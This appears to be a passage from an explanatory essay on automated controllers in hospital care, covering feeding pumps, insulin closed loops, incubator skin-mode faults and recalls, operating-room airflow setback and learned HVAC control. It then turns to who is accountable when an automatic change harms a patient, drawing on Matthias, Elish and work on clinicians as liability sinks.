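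Leaving out the routine checks did no detectable harm. The trial combined survival and ventilator-free days into one outcome, and the median was 25 days out of 30 in both groups. The odds ratio for a worse result without the checks was 0.95, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.86 to 1.05, well below the limit of 1.2 that the researchers had set in advance. Ventilator-associated pneumonia affected 6.0 per cent of children without routine checks and 5.4 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

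The routine checks slightly reduced how much the children were fed. Staff stopped feeding because of stomach volume in 19.3 per cent of the children who had routine checks, against 4.0 per cent of the others. After 72 hours, the children who had the checks had received 76.8 per cent of their energy needs, and the others 80.3 per cent. Tume and colleagues say the gain from skipping the checks is small, but skipping them also means less work. They recommend that units abandon the routine check.

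Software that read stomach volume every six hours and paused the feed above a threshold would therefore automate a rule that brings no measurable benefit. Every reading could be correct and every pause within the software's authorised range. If the pump then made up the missed volume, the day's total would appear on target, and a dietitian reviewing it would have little reason to ask whether the pauses had been necessary.

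However, the trial does not show that smART+ pauses feeds needlessly. Its subjects were children, and a syringe is a poor guide to what the stomach holds, whereas smART+ continuously monitors the gullet for liquid. Kagan and colleagues knew of an earlier trial in adults with a similar result. They argue that feeding intolerance may occur in short episodes that manual checks miss but a fast controller can manage. This is plausible, but they compared the whole system with standard care and concede that they cannot separate the contribution of each feature.

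A better test would give every patient the same sensor tube and switch off the automatic pause for half of them. Innolitics lists a sensor tube for newborns, Entarik NI, that tracks the tube's position and reflux but is not described as controlling the feed.

### TPN2.0 and the doctor's approval

Premature babies whose guts cannot yet absorb food depend on parenteral nutrition. At Stanford's children's hospital, providing it takes six people and several hours each day. A neonatologist or pharmacist writes the prescription, a dietitian and a second pharmacist check it, a compounding pharmacy makes the mixture, and two nurses give it and verify it. Stanford University's *AI can help doctors give intravenous nutrition to preemies, study finds* (2025) describes a system meant to simplify this work.

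Researchers trained TPN2.0 on 79,790 prescriptions for 5,913 babies, collected over ten years and linked to the babies' later outcomes. The algorithm grouped similar prescriptions, and the researchers found that 15 standard formulas came close to what the hospital's experts would have ordered individually. TPN2.0 also predicts which of the 15 a baby needs each day, so it might suggest formula 8 for five days and then formula 3 for a week. The team checked its predictions on 63,273 prescriptions for 3,417 babies at the University of California, San Francisco. HealthDay's *AI model can optimize standardize total parenteral nutrition formulas* gives the correlation with the experts' choices as 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

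High agreement with past practice is evidence against gross errors, but it cannot show that the algorithm's suggestions are better than past practice. For that, the researchers had two other pieces of evidence. In a blinded comparison, ten neonatologists read the records of past patients and chose between the real prescription and the algorithm's. They consistently preferred the algorithm's, but they were judging only from records, and no baby received the algorithm's prescription.

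The second piece of evidence came from old records, in which babies whose prescriptions had differed greatly from the algorithm's choice had higher rates of death, sepsis and bowel disease. Better formulas might have prevented some of these outcomes. But the sickest babies are also the most likely to need an unusual mixture, and they would have fared worse on any formula. It is hard to separate these two explanations using records alone.

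TPN2.0 also depends on what staff have entered. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* (Mauldin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a newborn whose blood sodium fell. The system raised the sodium in its recommendation, then lowered it again after the level recovered. Without the laboratory result in the record, the system would not have had that reason to change the formula. Shabnam Gaskari, the hospital's chief pharmacy officer, told Stanford University that this weakness is why a clinician must review each suggestion. An outside comment in the Danish medical journal Ugeskrift for Læger noted that the study did not discuss mother's milk given by tube. Premature babies in Denmark often get most of their nutrition this way, which affects what the intravenous feed should contain.

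Clinical testing has begun in Stanford's neonatal unit, according to Compare the Cloud's *AI-guided neonatal nutrition technology*. Two of the system's developers founded Takeoff41, the company sponsoring the trial. TrialX's *AI-driven Total Parenteral Nutrition Platform* describes a plan to enrol 260 babies, with doctors able to accept, change or reject every suggestion. The main outcome is how often doctors accept the suggestions. Researchers will also track other outcomes, including growth, laboratory values, complications and deaths.

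The acceptance rate is an odd measure of a system whose main safeguard is the doctor's review. A rate of 95 per cent could mean that the suggestions are excellent, or that busy doctors have stopped reading them closely. Mauldin and colleagues warn that overreliance on AI may make clinicians less attentive. Nima Aghaeepour, who led the research, says in the Children's Hospital Association's *Making AI Actionable in the NICU* (2026) that he wants the output to be as simple as "use bag number three". Such an instruction is easy to follow but gives a tired doctor little to question. The acceptance rate would be more informative if researchers also reported how often doctors caught suggestions based on incomplete records. In 2025, Stanford's researchers described their next step as a randomised trial in which some babies would receive manually written prescriptions. That trial would come closer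 to showing whether babies benefit.

TPN2.0 chooses a baby's entire intravenous formula but needs approval, while smART+ inflates a balloon in a patient's gullet without it. The time available explains this difference better than the importance of the decision. Intravenous feed is decided daily, so a doctor can review the choice first, whereas a reflux may be over in ten seconds. Most other AI for feeding in intensive care is closer to TPN2.0, or does even less. Mauldin and colleagues mainly describe predictions, such as which patients will not tolerate a tube feed. According to Medindia's *Can AI Help ICU Patients Get the Nutrition They Need?*, NutriSighT, a model that forecasts underfeeding every four hours, also leaves the response to staff.

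### When the feed stops and the insulin continues

Many patients on artificial feeding also need insulin, because a steady supply of carbohydrate raises their blood glucose. Suppose a feed contains 120 g of carbohydrate per litre. At 62.5 mL an hour it supplies 7.5 g an hour, and staff set the insulin rate to match. If the feed stops for three hours, the patient misses 22.5 g of carbohydrate while the insulin keeps lowering their glucose. Very low glucose can cause seizures and loss of consciousness, and a sedated patient cannot report the early symptoms. If the feed then restarts at 75 mL an hour, it supplies 9 g an hour, and the old insulin rate is too low.

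Both devices may be following their orders. The feeding pump is allowed to pause and the insulin pump is allowed to run, but the person who chose the insulin rate assumed that feed would be arriving. A hospital that approves each controller separately can miss this danger because it appears only when the two run together.

One answer is to let a second controller react to the patient's glucose. Boughton, Bally and colleagues tested this in *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support* (2019), with 43 patients on ordinary wards in Cambridge and Bern who were receiving tube or intravenous feeding. In 21 of them, a sensor under the skin measured glucose, an algorithm calculated a new insulin rate every 12 minutes, and a pump delivered it. The other 22 had conventional insulin injections. The algorithm received no information about the feed, so it could respond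 to a stopped feed only after the patient's glucose began to change.

Even so, patients in the closed-loop group spent 68.4 per cent of the time in the target range of 5.6 to 10.0 mmol/L, compared with 36.4 per cent in the other group. Both groups spent a median of 0.5 per cent of the time below 3.9 mmol/L, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, which the researchers defined as below 2.2 mmol/L. *Management of Glucose Control in Noncritically Ill, Hospitalized Patients*, a systematic review, rates the trial as having a low risk of bias. However, the trial was small and measured glucose control, so it cannot show whether patients recovered faster or lived longer.

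Safety rules capped the insulin rate and suspended delivery when glucose reached 4.2 mmol/L or was falling quickly. Suspension cannot stop insulin already under the skin from acting. Two closed-loop patients had four episodes below 3.5 mmol/L in total, compared with nine episodes in five patients on injections. In one of the closed-loop episodes, glucose fell to 2.9 mmol/L. The usual treatment is carbohydrate by mouth or through the feeding tube, but this patient was not fully conscious and the tube was blocked, so staff gave glucose into a vein. Boughton and colleagues mention the blockage as a reason for the intravenous treatment and do not say that it caused the fall, but a blocked tube can stop both the feed and the usual treatment at the same time.

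In an earlier trial with tube-fed intensive care patients, Leelarathna, English and colleagues (2013) used an algorithm that could direct dextrose, a form of glucose, as well as insulin (*Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements*). They recorded no reading below 4.0 mmol/L in 48 hours. Adding dextrose would also widen what the software is allowed to do to the patient, and a sensor that wrongly read low could then cause it to give dextrose the patient didn't need.

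Changes in the sugar supply can lower glucose even when no insulin pump is running. *Feasibility of automated insulin delivery guided by continuous glucose monitoring*, a study of premature babies, reports two low glucose readings that coincided with changes of intravenous fluids. One came before the closed loop started, when the baby was receiving no insulin, and the other on day 6, days after the closed-loop period ended.

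The more direct remedy is to connect the devices, so that the insulin controller receives a signal when the feed stops and can reduce the insulin before the patient's glucose falls. But a feeding system may pause hundreds of times a day for a few seconds each, and an insulin pump that stopped every time would deliver too little insulin. Engineers could make the controller respond only to pauses of, say, 15 minutes or more. Even then, it should not always stop insulin entirely, because patients with type 1 diabetes, whom Boughton and colleagues excluded, make almost no insulin of their own and can become dangerously ill without any, whether or not they are being fed.

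## Controllers that adjust rooms and incubators

Incubators and ventilation systems can become unsafe when a condition they depend on changes, just as an insulin rate that was right during feeding becomes dangerous when the feed stops. An incubator in skin mode heats the baby correctly only while its probe is touching the baby, and an energy-saving ventilation system is safe only if the room where it has reduced the airflow is empty.

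### How an incubator follows a baby's skin

Incubators have two common heating modes. In air mode, staff choose an air temperature and the incubator holds it. In skin mode, also called servo control, staff choose a temperature for the baby's skin, and the incubator warms or cools the air to reach it. In *Body temperature instability and respiratory morbidity*, a study of very small premature babies, staff set skin mode to between 36.5 and 37.2 °C. Nurses moved and reattached the skin probe at least every six to eight hours and checked the skin beneath it.

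In the earlier example, a loose probe measured the 33 °C air, and the incubator heated as if the baby were cold. Suppose 33 °C air had been just warm enough to hold the baby's skin at the 36.5 °C that staff had set. The heater would warm the air until both the air and the probe reached 36.5 °C, when the error would be zero.

The baby was never cold and is now overheating. Before the probe came off, the baby's own heat kept the skin 3.5 °C warmer than the air. If that gap stayed the same, the skin would be heading for 40 °C. This is a rough estimate, but premature babies can do little to cool themselves. The display shows 36.5 °C, which is the target. An alarm may have sounded when the reading dropped, but the reading has since recovered, and a nurse could reasonably conclude that the baby had warmed up.

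The manual for Dräger's Caleo incubator, copied in ManualsLib's *Positioning the peripheral temperature sensor (white)*, warns of this risk and tells staff to check regularly that the probe is attached. It adds that the air would not rise above 39 °C. That cap limits the harm but would not help in the example, where the air never gets that hot. The manual also warns against putting the probe under the baby, where its reading would be closer to the baby's core temperature. This is normally higher than skin temperature, so the controller would give too little heat.

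### What the recalls show

A radiant warmer heats a baby on an open bed from above. Because there is no enclosed air to warm, a loose probe in a 24 °C room may never reach 36.5 °C, and the heater can stay near full power. Dräger's *Important safety notice* (2016) describes a Babytherm 8004 whose heater ran continuously at high output while someone was preparing the warmer for use. The warmer was in skin mode, but its probe was not touching a patient.

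The danger in that case was fire. According to Sami's *UK Sends Out Safety Alerts for Infant Warmers, Ventilators*, the UK regulator warned that the heating element could overheat and release hot particles, and advised staff to use manual mode instead. RecallCheck's *Babytherm 8004/8010, Infant Warmer, Class II device* lists 1,599 units in the US recall. Class II covers faults that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that are unlikely to cause serious harm.

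The case confirms that a real device can keep heating when its probe is not on a patient. It does not show how often babies overheat this way, because no baby was in the warmer and 1,599 is the number of units the company recalled, not the number that failed.

A different fault in some GE Giraffe incubators could change the setpoint itself. The German regulator BfArM's *Safety Notice concerning a corrective action of the incubators Giraffe* (2013) reports that the affected units, made between August and December 2012, could randomly overwrite their heater or oxygen setpoints when staff switched them on or when power returned after a failure. McCaffrey's *Class 1 Recall* (2013) reports that the setpoint changed to 0, the heater or oxygen supply turned off, and alarms might not warn staff. US regulators placed the recall in Class I, the most serious category. Comparing the heater's output with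 its setpoint would not reveal the fault, since both would be zero, so a nurse would have to compare the setpoint with the temperature staff had originally chosen.

According to the FDA, GE told customers in April 2020 that certain Giraffe incubators made before 2012 could deliver a different oxygen level from the one displayed.

A software update can also change how two automatic functions interact. Dräger's Babyleo incubator can gradually lower the air temperature, over a period set by the hospital's protocol, to prepare a baby for an open bed. According to TGA's *Babyleo TN500 IncuWarmer* (2021), an Australian recall notice, recent software versions stopped this hospital-approved process when staff activated Kangaroo Mode, a function for skin-to-skin care.

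### Staff who think the probe only displays a temperature

GE HealthCare advertises that skin mode adjusts the heat "with no alarms or manual assistance required". In a neonatal unit described in *Applying Human Factors Engineering Methods for Risk Assessment of a Neonatal Incubator*, staff used skin mode in 43 per cent of incubators and air mode in the rest, but the nurses believed that skin mode only monitored the baby's temperature and sounded an alarm if it changed. In a usability test, 14 of 15 volunteers gave a similar explanation, and none connected skin mode with changes in air temperature.

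A nurse who believes this would see a loose probe as a missing reading, when the heater is responding to the wrong temperature. Staff in the unit checked each baby with an armpit thermometer every three hours, so a baby whose probe came off just after a check could overheat for nearly three hours before the next one.

Air mode avoids this danger, because a loose skin probe has no effect on the heater. But the incubator does not respond when the baby becomes too hot or too cold. In the survey reported in *Target Body Temperature in Very Low Birth Weight Infants*, 68 per cent of participating neonatal units preferred air mode. *Thermoregulation, incubator humidity, and skincare practices*, a review covering the smallest babies, found little evidence that either mode was better.

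### Two loops in one operating room

An operating room needs a suitable temperature and a higher pressure than the corridor, and both depend on the same flow of air. If 2,000 cubic metres of cool air enter the room each hour and the return duct removes 1,800, the other 200 escape around the door and keep the corridor's air out. When the room gets too cold, the temperature loop partly closes the supply damper, and the inflow might fall to 1,500. If the return duct still removed 1,800, the room would draw in 300 from the corridor, along with any germs in that air. The pressure loop prevents this by partly closing the return damper until the outflow is 1,300.

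For the Baghdad operating rooms, *Design and Implementation of a Cascade Control System* models the temperature with this equation:

C × dT/dt = m × c × (Ts − T) + Q

Here C is the heat capacity of the room's air, T is its temperature, m is the mass of air supplied each second, c is the specific heat of air, Ts is the temperature of the supply air, and Q is the heat from people and equipment. The ratio C/(m × c) is the time the room takes to get 63 per cent of the way to a new temperature. If C includes only the air, this equals the time for one air change, which is three minutes at 20 air changes an hour or 12 minutes at five. Walls and equipment make a real room respond more slowly.

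Once the temperature settles, the room is warmer than the supply air by Q/(m × c), where Q is the rate of heat released in the room, m is the mass flow rate of the air and c is its specific heat. If the surgical team and their equipment keep the room 5 degrees warmer than the supply air at 20 air changes an hour, the same heat would keep it 20 degrees warmer at five air changes an hour. The room would therefore heat up by 15 degrees unless the controller also cooled the supply air. A system that cuts airflow because it wrongly treats an operating room as empty can cool the people in it much less, and it dilutes germs more slowly.

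*Evaluate and implement operating room airflow setback*, from the American Society for Health Care Engineering, quotes the 2013 edition of ASHRAE Standard 170, which requires at least 20 air changes an hour in an operating room and a pressure at least 2.5 pascals above all adjoining spaces "at all times". The lowest pressure in the Baghdad tests, 3 pascals, was only half a pascal above this minimum. ASHRAE has since revised the standard, including in 2017 and 2021, so a hospital has to check which edition applies to it.

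The limits engineers enter also vary. ASHE gives a humidity range of 20 to 60 per cent, the Texas code requires 30 to 60, and the Baghdad engineers aimed for 40 to 60. At 35 per cent, a controller with the Baghdad settings would add moisture, while one with either American range would make no change.

### Turning down an empty room

Keeping an empty operating room at full airflow uses a lot of energy. ASHE notes that a typical system cools the air to as low as 52 °F (11 °C) and then reheats it. The 2013 edition of Standard 170 therefore allows setback, an automatic reduction in airflow when nobody is using the room. The room must keep the required pressure difference, and the system must restore the full number of air changes whenever the room is occupied. Some local codes set their own minimum for setback.

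ASHE advises hospitals to involve surgeons, infection control staff and facilities staff early in the design. The infection control officer should help set the minimum airflow, because keeping a room clean may take more air than keeping it pressurised. ASHE also suggests lowering the airflow in stages and checking whether dust builds up on surfaces. It generally prefers to reduce only the airflow and leave temperature and humidity unchanged, so that the room is ready again quickly.

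The main difficulty is deciding whether the room is empty. A timetable fails when surgery runs late, so ASHE says it needs an override. Sensors that combine sound, infrared and motion detection would be less likely to miss the nearly motionless surgical team in the earlier example. Manual switches depend on staff remembering to use them. Software can also use the hospital's surgical records. In a plan for 14 orthopaedic rooms, the system would raise the airflow to 20 air changes an hour for a scheduled operation and lower it once the operation was recorded as finished. The hospital intended to run every room at full airflow for about six months before trying any reduction.

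A birthing centre with four caesarean rooms planned to always keep one at full airflow. When that room came into use, the system would bring the next one up to operating conditions. ASHE explains that a room may need several minutes to get ready, which is impractical for an unscheduled caesarean. At 20 air changes an hour, evenly mixed air takes about seven minutes to clear 90 per cent of accumulated contamination. Both projects were still under way when ASHE described them, so they show careful planning but not how well setback works.

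Johnson Controls, which sells building control systems, reports a pilot in two of the more than 30 operating rooms at an unnamed US hospital. Its *Hospital gains visibility into OR conditions* says the system used occupancy sensors and surgical schedules to adjust temperature, humidity and pressure automatically, without intervention from clinical staff. The hospital had abandoned an earlier attempt because it disrupted clinical work. The company's *Smarter HVAC control for your operating room* says that operating rooms there were occupied only 28 per cent of the time and that the system saved $450 per room per month. It also reports no clinical disruption, even during a network outage.

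The company claims energy savings of 40 per cent per room, which is plausible. A room that ran at 20 air changes an hour for 28 per cent of the time and at five for the rest would average 9.2, or 54 per cent less air than a room always at 20. The company's estimate of $160,000 in savings across the hospital is less certain, because it assumes that results from two rooms would apply to all the others.

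The safety claim is harder to judge because Johnson Controls does not say how long the pilot lasted, how often the system reduced airflow while people were in the room, or how low the pressure fell. Running without clinical staff does not in itself conflict with ASHE's advice, since clinicians can help design a system that later works automatically. The company also provides a manual override on a display in the room. But it says that the system adjusts temperature and humidity, which ASHE usually prefers to leave alone, and that it restores ready conditions "instantly". A fan can speed up within seconds, but the room's temperature takes longer to recover, which is why the birthing centre left temperature out of its setback.

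### When comfort is a cost

Setback follows rules that engineers wrote. A learned controller uses a score that combines energy use and comfort to determine when to reduce heating or cooling. Its designers can penalise discomfort in the score or set a comfort limit that the controller must not cross.

Suppose that letting a room drift one degree outside its permitted range saves 3 units of energy, and the designers set a penalty of 2 units for doing so. The controller comes out 1 unit ahead by letting the room drift, so it does. With a penalty of 4 units, it would hold the temperature. A hard limit would forbid the drift however much energy it saved. In general, a controller that treats comfort as a cost minimises

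energy + w × violation

where the violation measures how far, and for how long, the room is outside its range, and w is the weight the designers give it. With a hard limit, the controller minimises energy alone and must keep the violation at zero. The controller that lets the room drift is working as designed. Whoever chose the penalty of 2 decided how much energy would justify leaving a patient cold, perhaps without thinking of it in those terms.

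*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated house in Brussels. It tested two learned controllers and one that planned ahead using a model of the building, with 12 weights from 0.02 to 2. At low weights, the best-scoring choice was not to heat at all. Over 14 days, this produced 2,390 degree-hours of violation, an average of about seven degrees outside the comfort range. At the highest weight, violations fell to between 6 and 14 degree-hours, and the three controllers differed by at most 2 per cent in energy use, so the weight mattered more than the algorithm.

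Hard limits reduced the violations, but the planning controller still had 4.3 degree-hours of violation, and the learned controllers had 7.5 and 12.7. No controller could have met the limit at every moment, because the house had no cooling and a test could start with the temperature already out of range. The researchers therefore had to implement the hard limit as a very large penalty. In the learned controllers, this penalty applied to the average expected violation, so it could not guarantee that the temperature would be in range at any particular moment.

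An ordinary proportional–integral controller did much worse, with 59 degree-hours of violation. About half of this came in the two hours after the permitted range changed, because the controller had no forecast of the change and did not start heating early. Learned control can therefore reduce violations compared with a fixed rule, but it does not guarantee that the limits will be kept.

The measure is poorly suited to patients. One hour at four degrees too cold counts the same as four hours at one degree too cold, but a premature baby might be in much more danger from the first.

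### Learned control in real buildings

A learned policy can tune an ordinary controller, replace it, choose its setpoints, or work with a planning controller. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) points out that these arrangements give the policy different degrees of authority over the same equipment. A policy that chooses setpoints is probably the easiest for a hospital to restrict, because simple software can reject any setpoint outside an approved range before it reaches the controller.

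BCOOLER, a learned controller for cooling plants, works in this way. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes live tests on a university campus and in a mixed-use building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each step, BCOOLER samples many possible actions and keeps those that satisfy

predicted value + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

BCOOLER then usually chooses the action with the lowest predicted energy use. Suppose the cooling water must stay at or below 8 °C, and one action is predicted to bring it to 7.5 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.4 degrees. The cautious estimate is 7.9 °C with α set to 1, so the action remains available, but it rises to 8.3 °C with α set to 2, so BCOOLER discards the action. If no action passes, the building returns to its previous rule-based control.

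The tests lasted about three months at each site, with BCOOLER and the ordinary controls running on alternate days. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less cooling-plant energy than the ordinary controls on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building, and it met the comfort limits about as often. The developers can guarantee that BCOOLER's commands stay within limits, but keeping future temperatures within limits depends on its predictions. Both the predictions and the estimates of their uncertainty could be wrong in conditions that are rare in its training data. The test is closer to healthcare because the clinic shared the building's cooling plant, but BCOOLER was not controlling a ward or an operating room.

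A newer system for hotels, described in *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), has so far run only in shadow mode on 104 heating and cooling units, recommending valve positions without changing them. A fixed software rule, which the learned policy cannot alter, limits each change to 10 percentage points every five minutes. This slows a bad decision but does not prevent it, because the valve could still go from closed to fully open in 50 minutes. Ali and colleagues say they have not established how the system would affect comfort or energy use in a real building.

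Its comfort penalty also reflects its intended use in hotels. The penalty reaches its maximum at 2 degrees off target, so a 5-degree error is penalised no more than a 2-degree one. Unlike a hotel guest, a sedated patient cannot complain or move if the room is 5 degrees too hot.

Searches have found no learned controller running a hospital's ventilation. *Hospital Ventilation Optimization* (2025) describes a system for a dental hospital and mentions an experiment there to verify it, but its main airflow results come from simulations, in which droplets from a patient's mouth left the treatment area in 159 seconds instead of 418. The simulation used a pressure of −0.5 bar at the return vent, which is 20,000 times the 2.5-pascal difference that Standard 170 requires for an operating room. The figure may be a unit error, and it makes the result hard to apply to a real hospital. The design also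 gives infection control, energy efficiency and comfort equal weight in one score. This extends the comfort-as-cost problem to infection, because a large enough energy saving could outweigh a small increase in risk.

Light and noise also matter in intensive care, because poor sleep may contribute to delirium, a sudden confusion common among very ill patients. Lamps that brighten in the morning and dim at night operate without staff approval, but they follow a clock. A noise meter that lights up when a ward becomes loud only alerts staff, who still have to reduce the noise. A closed loop would have to measure a patient's sleep or agitation and adjust the room in response. Searches have found no intensive care unit in which software does this by itself.

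## Who is accountable for an automatic change

Suppose a dietitian orders 1,500 mL of feed for a patient over 24 hours, starting at 8 a.m. The pump runs at 62.5 mL an hour until 10 p.m., when the patient vomits and a nurse stops it. She restarts it at 2 a.m., expecting the old rate, but the pump's software spreads the remaining 625 mL over the last six hours, at 104 mL an hour. At 4 a.m. the patient vomits again, inhales some of the feed and develops pneumonia.

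The hospital's protocol allows catch-up feeding only for patients who are tolerating the feed, and never above 90 mL an hour. The contractor who installed the pumps left the ceiling at the maker's default of 120. The increase was therefore unauthorised, and someone who asks who is accountable for it may mean any of four things:

1. Who or what caused the change?
2. Who deserves blame for it?
3. Who must pay for the harm?
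4. Who must explain what happened and put it right?

The causes of the change include the nurse's restart, the catch-up rule and the default ceiling. The contractor deserves blame if the hospital told him to enter 90 and he forgot, but perhaps not if nobody mentioned the protocol. The hospital's insurer may have to pay even if nobody deserves blame. The head of nursing may owe the family an explanation even though she was at home asleep. An accountability gap exists when a harmful change has causes but no person or organisation can fairly or practically be held to account for it. There can be such a gap in blame even when someone has to pay.

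Hospitals often leave accountability unsettled. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes legal liability, clinicians' duties, institutional governance and vendors' obligations, and finds that the studies it covers give too little detail on all four. In one study, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was accountable for 12 missed cases.

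### The argument for a gap

The philosophical argument for a gap owes its best-known form to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Applied to an overnight change in a hospital, it runs as follows:

1. People answer only for what they could control and foresee.
2. Bedside staff could neither control nor foresee this change.
3. Designers and managers shaped only the system's general behaviour, so they could not control or foresee this change either.
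4. Therefore nobody answers for it.

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. An operator who uses a machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, because she knows from the manual what the machine will do and can therefore control it. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the maker is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

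A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement, because no manual can describe what it will do after it has learned. Matthias gives the example of an office tower's lift system that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker may be able to prove that the software shortens waiting times in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. The maker also could not have eliminated such errors, because the system learns by making them.

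Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, consider only moral accountability, which they say requires a person to have control over the decision and enough understanding of it and its likely consequences. Their example is AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 features of a patient's record to recommend doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for each four-hour period. The record does not include fluid lost through the skin and breath, so the software may recommend more fluid even when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

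The doctor can refuse the advice, but the software adds little if she works out her own answer every time. When she accepts its answer without working out her own, she gives up much of her control and understanding. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved, including the developers and safety engineers, robustly meets the two conditions. The feeding pump gave the nurse no recommendation that she could refuse, so the claim that bedside staff lacked control is stronger for automatic controllers than for the advisory system Habli and colleagues discuss.

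### What people can answer for without being to blame

The requirement of control and foresight is much more convincing as a condition for blame than as a condition for the duty to explain. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, discusses a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the family an explanation and an apology, whereas someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that should not have been behind it owes neither. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, whose account Giubilini uses, explains that drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people, but nobody has a duty to guard against vases behind doors. On his view, a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to prevent it.

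Hospitals and clinicians have many duties of this kind because of their roles. The hospital put the pump into use and had a duty to keep the patient safe, so it owes the family an explanation even if no one there was careless. The nurse also owes an explanation of the restart, but giving one does not mean admitting fault.

Strict liability separates payment from blame, because a court orders a defendant to pay without asking whether it was careful. The usual reasons for it are that a maker profits from the product, can spread the cost of injuries through its prices and is well placed to make the next version safer. None of these reasons depends on whether the maker could have foreseen what a particular pump would do at a given moment. Matthias also describes accidents for which nobody is at fault and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance.

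### Who could have controlled the pump

The pump's design partly determines whether bedside staff could control the change. If the screen had shown "104 mL an hour" and required the nurse to confirm it, she could have refused. If the pump resumed without displaying the new rate, she had no practical way to intervene.

Some philosophers look instead at the decision to use the system. Giubilini cites Daniel Tigard, who argues that there is no responsibility gap, because people who choose an opaque system should consider its opacity when they choose it. This argument is persuasive when applied to the hospital's managers, who had months to ask how the pump caught up after a pause, but much less so when applied to a night nurse who found the pump already at the bedside.

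Managers may answer that they chose a system with better average results than ordinary care. Lang and colleagues, whom Giubilini also discusses, object that this answer assumes that such a standard is good enough, which is the point in dispute. For example, a hospital could cite the system's small average deviation from the planned volume in the smART+ trial, but that figure does not establish that making up the missed volume is safe in a patient who has just vomited.

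Designers often have more control than Matthias's argument allows. The maker of this pump wrote its catch-up rule, and anyone with that rule could have calculated that a pause from hour 14 to hour 18 would raise the rate by two-thirds. The argument does not apply to such a pump because the pump does not learn, and Matthias's account of ordinary machines already assigns responsibility for it. The same is true of nearly all the bedside devices and room controls that hospitals are known to use. His argument fits a control policy that keeps learning on the ward, and it can extend to an AI agent whose possible sequences of actions nobody could review in advance.

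Even when nobody can predict which patients an error will harm, people can often foresee how many errors to expect. Suppose tests show that one restart in 2,000 leads to a rate the patient cannot tolerate. If a hospital has 10,000 restarts a year, its managers should expect about five such cases. Matthias rejects this kind of answer because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error by any one of them. He is right that the figure does not show who is at fault. But five expected injuries a year are reason enough for a hospital to lower the ceiling on the rate and insure against the injuries that remain, and a hospital that does neither can deserve blame.

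Many people may also have had some control over the change, with none having enough to be held accountable alone. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) argues that companies that set out to influence treatment should owe patients a duty of care like a clinician's. Lang and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to share responsibility. But the maker can then blame the contractor, and the contractor can blame the hospital, while the patient waits. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, avoids this by assigning every use of AI to one or more identified people or organisations. The hospital is the obvious first choice, since it selected the pump, controls its settings and already has a relationship with the patient. It can then try to recover its costs from the others.

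So the argument establishes, at most, a gap in blame. An agent might cause harm that careful designers, managers and staff had all tried to prevent, and then nobody would deserve blame. The patient could still receive compensation and an explanation, as long as the law and the hospital had settled who must provide them.

### Blame on the nearest clinician

One person may get too much of the blame after an accident with an automatic system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, a human operator with limited control takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

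One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, so operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers reported "human error", although managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe, and workers had followed instructions to cut corners when testing valves.

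Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she criticises the coverage for concentrating on them and neglecting the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. She chose a few famous accidents, so her evidence shows that this can happen but not how often.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains how English law could produce the same result. An injured patient can sue the software company, but must identify a defect in the product, which requires expensive experts. It is easier to claim that the clinician was negligent. The clinician's employer then has to pay through vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their staff commit at work. The clinician can ask the software company to contribute, but must first show that the company is liable, and the contract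 may have excluded such claims. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares his own potential liability as a competing interest.

Clinicians can be harmed even if the employer pays, because vicarious liability requires a finding that the employee was at fault. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in patient-safety incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Clinicians may also learn to switch the system off, which would deprive later patients of any benefit it has.

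A better objection is that the nearest clinician is sometimes to blame. If the nurse had been trained on the 90 mL ceiling, saw 104 on the screen and walked away, the fact that the pump was automatic would not excuse her. A fair judgement depends on what she could see, what she could change and how long she had. Lawton and colleagues note that in many Tesla collisions the driver-assistance system gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful. A nurse has little more time than that if the alarm sounds only as the patient vomits.

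Lawton and colleagues suggest that AI should display the likely effects of each treatment and leave the choice to the clinician and patient. That could work for a decision about starting insulin, but it cannot work for a controller designed to act without a human decision. For such controllers, a more useful idea they discuss is an insurance scheme in which clinicians and software companies pool the risk, though they describe this as only a proposal.

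### The same night in a patient's room

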